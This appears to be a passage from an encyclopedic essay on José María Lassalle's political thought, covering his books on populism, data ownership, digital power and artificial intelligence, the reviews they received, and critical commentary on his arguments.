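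These people have given up the law and virtue that the citizens in *Liberales* used to limit power. As in that book, Lassalle blames market liberals for part of the damage.

"Totalitarianism" is the weakest part of the argument. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century banned rival parties, controlled the press and ruled through terror. Most Western populists in 2017 were competing in elections, and many lost. Lassalle shows that their idea of the people is hostile to pluralism, a serious charge, but a movement can be illiberal without being totalitarian. Many Spaniards also used the word "caste" because they were angry about corruption cases, several of which involved his own party, the PP, and a trauma in the Western mind does not explain that anger.

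Íñigo Errejón, a founder of the left-wing party Podemos, answered Lassalle in *El País* in September 2017. Errejón was the party's main interpreter of Ernesto Laclau, an Argentine theorist who saw populism as a way of doing politics with no fixed ideology. In Laclau's account, a leader joins many unmet demands into a common cause against those in power, and the "people" exists only once this has happened. Such a movement could widen democracy by bringing in groups that institutions had ignored. Lassalle and Laclau describe much the same process, and the dispute is over whether the new majority will accept legal limits and the possibility of defeat. Laclau's theory gives no guarantee that it will, while Lassalle's does not explain well how excluded groups can be heard when institutions do not respond.

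The political scientist Manuel Arias Maldonado, who had written on emotion in politics, discussed the book in *Revista de Libros* in March 2018. Another academic reply, *Claroscuros populistas*, was largely favourable. It called Lassalle's diagnosis original and plausible, credited him with drawing attention to neglected causes of populism, and sought to complement his theses rather than refute them.

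### Social networks and demagogy

Three months after leaving office, Lassalle directly linked populism to the technology he had been in charge of. He did so in an interview with Jaime de Althaus of the Peruvian newspaper *El Comercio*, dated 3 September 2018 and titled *La demagogia populista convence a las mayorías*.

Lassalle argued that social networks work through emotional stimuli. They create loops in which users hear their own opinions repeated, and push those loops towards fanaticism. A message of a few characters can denounce something effectively but has no room for an argument. Democracy needs argument because, in the view he took from the philosopher Karl Popper, public truth emerges when people test each other's claims. Voters who feel they live in a permanent emergency want an immediate decision and care less about the reasons for it. A leader can satisfy them by seeming to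 share their suffering, even without a solution.

Lassalle nevertheless called the degradation of politics "a transitory phenomenon". He expected liberty and equality, which he believed define political life, to produce new narratives and a stable alternation between parties. He thought the new parties in Spain, Italy and Germany were already regrouping into the old centre-right and centre-left blocs. He also favoured the French electoral system, in which the first round allows many candidates and the second makes voters choose between the leading ones.

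This optimism is hard to reconcile with his account of the networks. If they are designed to reward emotion, they will still do so after the parties have found better ideas. His answer was regulation, and he warned that without democratic limits big data could become a "ciberleviatán", the word he used as a book title the following year. He wanted digital rights and a theory of property in data, so that people could negotiate with technology companies over the value of what they produce online. Citing Smith's distrust of businessmen, he called for a minimal state in the digital world that would protect data and define who owned it.

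De Althaus also drew out a more hopeful view from Lassalle, who expected artificial intelligence to strengthen democracy by exposing networks of corruption and patronage. Lassalle's call for digital rights and data ownership closely follows the questions his office had put out for consultation a year earlier, though he had not turned these ideas into law as secretary of state.

### June 2018

On 24 May 2018 Spain's National Court convicted former PP officials in the Gürtel corruption case and ruled that the party had profited from the scheme. Congress removed Rajoy on 1 June by 180 votes to 169, with one abstention, and Pedro Sánchez of the PSOE became prime minister. Digital policy passed to the new economy minister, Nadia Calviño. On 11 June Pilar del Castillo, a PP member of the European Parliament, said she trusted Calviño but complained that no one in the new cabinet had yet mentioned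 digitisation, according to *Pilar del castillo (pp) reprocha al nuevo gobierno desinterés por lo digital* (2018). *Real Decreto 1046/2018* (2018) shows that by August the office was part of the economy ministry and had been renamed the secretariat of state for digital progress.

Lassalle no longer had a seat in Congress, so the change of government left him without any political position. In July the PP chose Pablo Casado as leader over Soraya Sáenz de Santamaría, who had signed the patronage bill with Lassalle. In the September interview he criticized parties as an outsider. He compared part of what some of them offered to junk television, and said that reform had to begin with exemplary conduct by politicians. He wanted politicians to declare their wealth on entering and leaving politics, and offices to police conflicts of interest. He did not mention the PP or the Gürtel verdict, but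 his reforms were aimed at the kind of conduct that had just brought down the government he served.

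## Books, columns and teaching on digital power since 2018

Lassalle returned to university teaching after he left government, and he also works as a private consultant. In June 2026 he was professor of the philosophy of law, his original subject, at Comillas Pontifical University (ICADE) in Madrid, where he researched how digital technology and artificial intelligence affect society. He also directed the Forum for Technological Humanism at ESADE, a business and law school based in Barcelona, wrote for the newspapers *El País* and *La Vanguardia*, and contributed to the radio networks RNE and SER. These details come from La Voz de Lanzarote's *José María Lassalle addresses in the FCM the human challenge* (2026), a notice of a lecture he was about to give. It lists three books since 2018, all published by Arpa, the latest in 2024.

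### *Ciberleviatán* (2019)

The title of Lassalle's *Ciberleviatán* adapts that of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In Hobbes's account, people who fear one another agree to obey a sovereign, who is not a party to the agreement and does not answer to them. Lassalle warns that people may soon make a similar agreement to obey a system of data and algorithms. The Mexican historian Enrique Krauze summarised the argument in a prologue dated April 2019.

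Lassalle's argument starts with the record of tastes, wishes, opinions and family circumstances that people leave when they work, shop and relax online. Companies and governments take this record without paying for it and feed it to algorithms, the most ambitious of which are designed to reveal more about people than they know about themselves. Dorneles (2025), a Brazilian lawyer, writes in *Metamorfose do Leviatã*, a chapter-by-chapter account, that Lassalle regards users as unpaid workers who produce data for the platforms' profit.

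García Martínez (2021), reviewing the book for the philosophy journal *SCIO*, describes how companies first extracted data, then analysed it to predict what people would do, and now use the predictions to lead people where the companies want. Lassalle calls the result "assisted liberty" (*libertad asistida*), in which people feel that they choose freely while systems use their data to predict and steer their choices. They accept the help because they face more information than they can sort and are afraid of deciding badly. Lassalle compares their condition to childhood because they no longer have to answer for what they choose. In his books on Locke, people come to own themselves by learning to answer for their thoughts and acts, so Lassalle considers it a serious loss when they are relieved of that responsibility.

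He also objects to the idea that a digital identity can replace the body. As Dorneles explains, Lassalle holds that liberals based citizenship and rights on the body, because through it people recognise each other as vulnerable and learn empathy. Transhumanists, who want to overcome the body's limits with technology, regard pain and mortality as faults to correct. Lassalle thinks people who spend their lives behind screens lose some of the empathy that democracy needs.

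The political step in Lassalle's argument depends on fear of unemployment. Krauze recalls the Luddites, the English artisans who broke textile machines in the early nineteenth century, and says their fears proved unfounded because industry created new jobs. Lassalle doubts that this will happen again, because machines can now replace mental as well as manual labour. People without work or confidence may then accept a minimum livelihood from a technological power in return for obedience. No one would need to use force, because people would welcome a system that offered order and security, even though it accounted to nobody for its decisions. Lassalle is suspicious of the universal basic income that large technology companies support, and Dorneles reports that he finds it closer to clientelism than to equality. In 2012 he had made the same charge against Spain's "named" culture grants.

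Lassalle (2019) placed this in a longer history in an essay for *El País* that June. He described early liberalism as a trench against fear. Toleration protected religious dissenters from the sovereign and property protected their wealth, at almost the same time as Hobbes was basing the modern state on fear. He argued that liberals had now lost this advantage because people feared a future without work under the rule of artificial intelligence, and progress seemed to threaten freedom. He thought this unspoken anxiety also helped explain the return of fascism.

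### Data as property

As a remedy, Lassalle proposes a new pact between people and technology. Krauze calls it a nod to Hobbes from a disciple of Locke, because the parties would agree on liberty instead of submission. The pact builds on the data ownership, digital rights and minimal state that Lassalle called for in his 2018 interview with *El Comercio*. According to Dorneles, the state would also control algorithms and confront monopolies. Lassalle expects Europe to lead because he considers the United States captive to Silicon Valley and China already authoritarian in its use of technology. Krauze calls the programme "technological liberalism", arguing that liberals have always tried to limit power and must now limit the power of those who control data and algorithms.

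Data ownership is the most Lockean part of the pact and the most doubtful. People can sell what they own, and most would probably trade their data for a free service, as they do now. The platforms would then hold the same data with a better legal title. Locke's own theory has the same difficulty when money allows some owners to accumulate without limit. One person's data also often describes other people, as a list of contacts does, so it is unclear who could sell it. Digital rights that nobody can sign away would stop people from trading away control of their data, but they need a state that inspects companies and enforces the rules, and that state would be hard to keep small.

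### Does prediction remove freedom?

Reviewers have mostly accepted the diagnosis. García Martínez finds the alarm sufficiently justified and complains only about missing punctuation in some very long sentences. He also sees some of the pessimism and powerlessness that Lassalle felt in office reflected in the book. *Un liberalismo para el siglo xxi* sets out the argument through long quotations and leaves open whether there is still room to defend liberty. Dorneles calls his article a critical analysis and starts from the hypothesis that the digital revolution moves decisions from people to code. But he works only from published texts, mainly *Ciberleviatán*, so he is unlikely to find the hypothesis false.

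None of the three examines the step the argument depends on. Prediction alone does not take away freedom. A waiter may know what a regular customer will order, and the customer still orders freely. Freedom is at risk when someone uses the prediction to change the choice in a way the chooser cannot notice or resist. Lassalle recognises this difference by separating the stage when companies predict from the stage when they prescribe, but he then needs to show that prescription works.

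García Martínez draws a comparison with supermarkets, which place products where shoppers are most likely to buy them. This can influence customers, but few people would say that a customer who walks past the display has lost her liberty. Better evidence would show how often people follow recommendations, what they would have chosen otherwise, and whether they later approve of their choices. None of the reviewers reports such evidence from the book. Lassalle himself concedes that the effect may not be complete when he writes of "potentially deterministic" patterns. He gives a plausible account of how people could lose the habit of choosing, but little evidence that they are losing it.

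Lassalle could have made a stronger argument from the republican tradition he defended in *Liberales*. Republican writers held that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, people are less free if a company can steer them and change the terms without their consent, and they have no means of appeal, whether or not an algorithm succeeds in determining their choices. Lassalle comes close to this when he complains that a technological elite acts without democratic control, and his fourth chapter is titled "Algorithm-law without Law". The claim would also be easier to check, because it depends on whether users can appeal against a decision or leave a service, which researchers can find out without measuring what goes on in users' minds.

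### *El liberalismo herido* (2021)

In *El liberalismo herido* ("Wounded Liberalism"), Lassalle connects his arguments about technology and populism. He opens with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and links it to two earlier shocks, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008. He had already used those two earlier shocks in 2017 to explain fear and resentment. In this book he adds the pandemic, which in his view made each of the older problems worse and tied them together.

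Each crisis damaged a promise. States of emergency did not restore security after 2001. The economy built on data and digital platforms, which Lassalle calls cognitive capitalism, did not bring prosperity to everyone after 2008. The pandemic then took away people's health. He thinks the old choice between security and liberty has become a choice between order and chaos, which liberals find much harder to answer. People long for someone or something to decide for them, because they are tired of being adults in Immanuel Kant's sense, who reason for themselves and take responsibility, and because global problems look so complicated that artificial intelligence seems the only way to manage them.

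The result could be a *democradura*, a word Lassalle takes from the French political theorist Pierre Rosanvallon. It combines *democracia* and *dictadura* and describes an illiberal government that keeps the outward appearance of a democracy. In Lassalle's version, a leader would use artificial intelligence to discipline an angry and divided public, whose lives would be largely automated in the service of order. He also expects the market to take over much of the state's role. He argues that the fascists of the 1930s wanted a total state, while their successors want a "total market" of consumers and users without rights as citizens. He traces this back to the free traders of the Manchester School in nineteenth-century England, who in his view reduced liberty to an economic idea. In *Liberales* he had mostly blamed twentieth-century liberals.

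The three dates account for the public mood better than for the regime. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey kept elections while weakening the courts and the independent press. They relied on constitutional changes and friendly media owners, and needed little artificial intelligence.

Lassalle also misreads the Capitol attack when he writes that the attempted coup failed because Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube blocked Donald Trump's accounts, not because institutions responded. He concludes that technology companies hold a digital sovereignty that supervises the sovereignty of the people. But police and other security forces had largely cleared the building before Twitter and Facebook locked Trump's accounts that evening, and Congress confirmed the election result early the next morning. The companies did show that they could silence a sitting president without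 asking a court, which is a good reason to worry about their power but does not mean that they saved the election.

Lassalle tries to avoid determinism, with mixed success. He borrows the French liberal Raymond Aron's description of himself as an "active pessimist" and calls the new order possible but avoidable. A few pages later he writes that the process is objectively more or less inevitable, although subjectively he still believes things can change.

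The last two chapters are titled "Spinoza Moment" and "Technological Humanism". Lassalle borrows the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza's distinction between a free multitude guided by hope and a subjugated one guided by fear. He expects crowds to dominate politics after the pandemic and wants individuals to cooperate in them willingly. Technological humanism is the view that human purposes and judgement should direct technology. García Martínez and Dorneles both find it already at the end of *Ciberleviatán*, but in this later book Lassalle has less confidence in the institutions that would carry it out. He writes that neither self-assured individualism nor democratic states as people have known them can deal with global problems. The 2019 pact relied on individual owners of data and a national state able to regulate, and by his own account both look weaker two years later.

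Lassalle answers that liberals have renewed their ideas before. In 1909 the economist J. A. Hobson published *The Crisis of Liberalism*, and he and other critics prepared the way for a more social form of liberalism. Lassalle wants a similar change now. *Un liberalismo para el siglo xxi* quotes him on a freedom that people judge in moral rather than material terms, and that depends on others because nobody can form a personality alone. He also put virtue before self-interest in 2010, but he tied virtue to property then and now ties it to cooperation.

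### *Civilización artificial* (2024)

The third book, *Civilización artificial*, is about artificial intelligence. Lassalle expects humans to live alongside machines more intelligent than they are, in an order he calls an artificial civilisation. He takes his central question from the Italian writer Claudio Magris, who saw a choice at the start of the century between fighting nihilism and carrying it to its final consequences. Lassalle calls AI "nihilist" when its makers keep increasing its power without asking what the power is for. A "human" AI would serve a purpose beyond its own growth. He considers AI inevitable, so he does not ask whether to build it. He thinks engineers are trained to advance the technology and are poorly placed to choose its purpose, so he looks to the humanities for doubt and prudence.

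Lassalle draws mainly on Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who wrote *The Human Condition* (1958). At the beginning of the space race, Arendt considered what would happen if people moved to the Moon or Mars. They would still be human, but for the first time they would live entirely under conditions they had made themselves. Lassalle thinks AI is bringing about the same change on Earth, as people move their identities into a virtual world that AI systems manage and machines fill the physical one. He considers this a bigger step than the one Arendt imagined, because people are remaking themselves as well as their surroundings.

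The comparison with settlers on Mars is useful but exaggerated. Settlers would die if their artificial environment failed, whereas people who spend the day online still eat, sleep and fall ill on Earth. Lassalle himself insisted on this in *Ciberleviatán* when he defended the body. His examples have also dated. He illustrates the new artificial identity with the metaverse, a planned network of shared virtual worlds.

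Lassalle is also more critical of English empiricism in this book than in his earlier work. He thinks it no accident that Alan Turing founded the study of machine intelligence in England in 1950. He traces the project to an English tradition that valued knowledge for the power it gives to change nature, and he includes Francis Bacon, Hobbes, Locke, Jeremy Bentham and Bertrand Russell in that tradition. In 2019, he had looked to Locke's theory of property to protect people from technological power.

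#### Strong AI by mid-century

Lassalle expects general AI, which he considered close in 2024, to carry out many different tasks and take them away from people. Strong AI would follow around the middle of the century, a date he presents as a general expectation without saying whose forecast it is. Machines would then reach "cognitive autonomy" and develop mental states, and people would have to live with an artificial "other" and decide whether to treat it as a tool or an equal.

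Lassalle's single date for cognitive autonomy covers both the ability to work on hard problems without supervision and having experiences. By late 2026 AI systems were writing complex software and proving new mathematical theorems, often with little human help, so his date is decades too late for the first meaning. These achievements do not settle whether machines have experiences, because a system could do all of this work without feeling anything.

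He has since drawn a firmer line between machines and people. La Voz de Lanzarote's notice of his June 2026 lecture in Lanzarote quotes him as expecting an AI that will be conscious but will need humans to supply the consciousness it lacks. The apparent contradiction probably arises because he uses the Spanish *conciencia* in both its senses, consciousness and conscience, as he does in his reading of Locke. He would then mean that machines will be aware of the world but unable to judge what they ought to do in it.

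#### Reception

The journalist Ricardo Dudda reviewed the book for Letras Libres (2024), the magazine that Krauze founded. He welcomed a critic who avoided both catastrophism and utopianism, and thought the book's most original feature was its frequent return to Hobbes, Locke and Arendt. He saw Lassalle as following Evgeny Morozov, an early critic of the belief that technology can solve every social problem, and Shoshana Zuboff, who described how platforms profit from personal data, but called him more moderate and liberal than either. He regretted the lack of notes and a bibliography. He also noted that the book does not cover ChatGPT and similar tools, though he accepted that AI is much more than these.

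Dudda agrees with Lassalle that people should ask what they want AI for instead of demanding a ban. Lassalle proposes rules that would give humans and machines what each is due according to its abilities and needs. He does not consider AI neutral, because it repeats its makers' prejudices and reflects existing power. AI also weakens the idea of merit, which has long justified some people's authority over others. This is awkward for a follower of Locke, who defended unequal fortunes partly as the result of hard work.

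Lassalle describes two rival models of digital power: a "digital Confucianism" in China, which joins despotism to consumption, and a "silicon Calvinism" in the United States, where a few companies dominate. He had earlier traced political liberty to Calvinist dissenters, but here he uses their name for monopolies. The platforms have far more information than governments about what happens online, and Dudda concludes that regulating them is almost impossible, though he ends by praising the book's call for democratic control of AI.

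### Talks and interviews

PROA Comunicación's *PROA Dialogues* describes a private meeting, hosted by a communications consultancy, where Lassalle gave business people more practical advice. He repeated a forecast that AI would take over 80% of present professional tasks by 2033 and that 10% of jobs would disappear, and told them to use the remaining years to find out what they could do that machines could not. His own answer was empathy with the people a decision affects. He also said that designers model everyday apps on the way children play, with endless scrolling to hold attention, and that the effects include poor mental health. His comparison between assisted liberty and childhood gains a more concrete basis from these examples, because a regulator could examine such design choices.

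In the Lanzarote lecture he planned to present generative AI as the first technology to compete with humans in the ability to act on the world. He saw the contest between the United States and China as driving its development. His remedy was education that values being over doing and encourages "authenticity". In 2019 he had proposed property rights, digital rights and regulation. Education may help people use AI well, but it gives them no power over the companies and governments that build it.

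In August 2026, Lassalle discussed migration as well as AI in an interview with the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* (Helft, 2026, *José María Lassalle*). After events in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, he called for a rational and agreed policy that would lead to more open societies, and said that Europe could not build its future on exclusion and homogeneity. In *El liberalismo herido*, he had defended an individual right to be different and warned that mass data analysis makes people more alike.

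Some people who want to regulate AI do not accept Lassalle's language of a technological will to power. López Blanco (2026) argues in *La inteligencia artificial*, published in *Letras Libres* that November, that the risk lies in the judgement of those who design, launch and manage the systems, and concludes that the law should regulate people instead of algorithms. Lassalle agrees that AI reflects its makers' interests, and his 2019 proposals largely targeted companies. But when he writes of an AI that wants to surpass human intelligence, he makes it harder to see which people should be held responsible for it.
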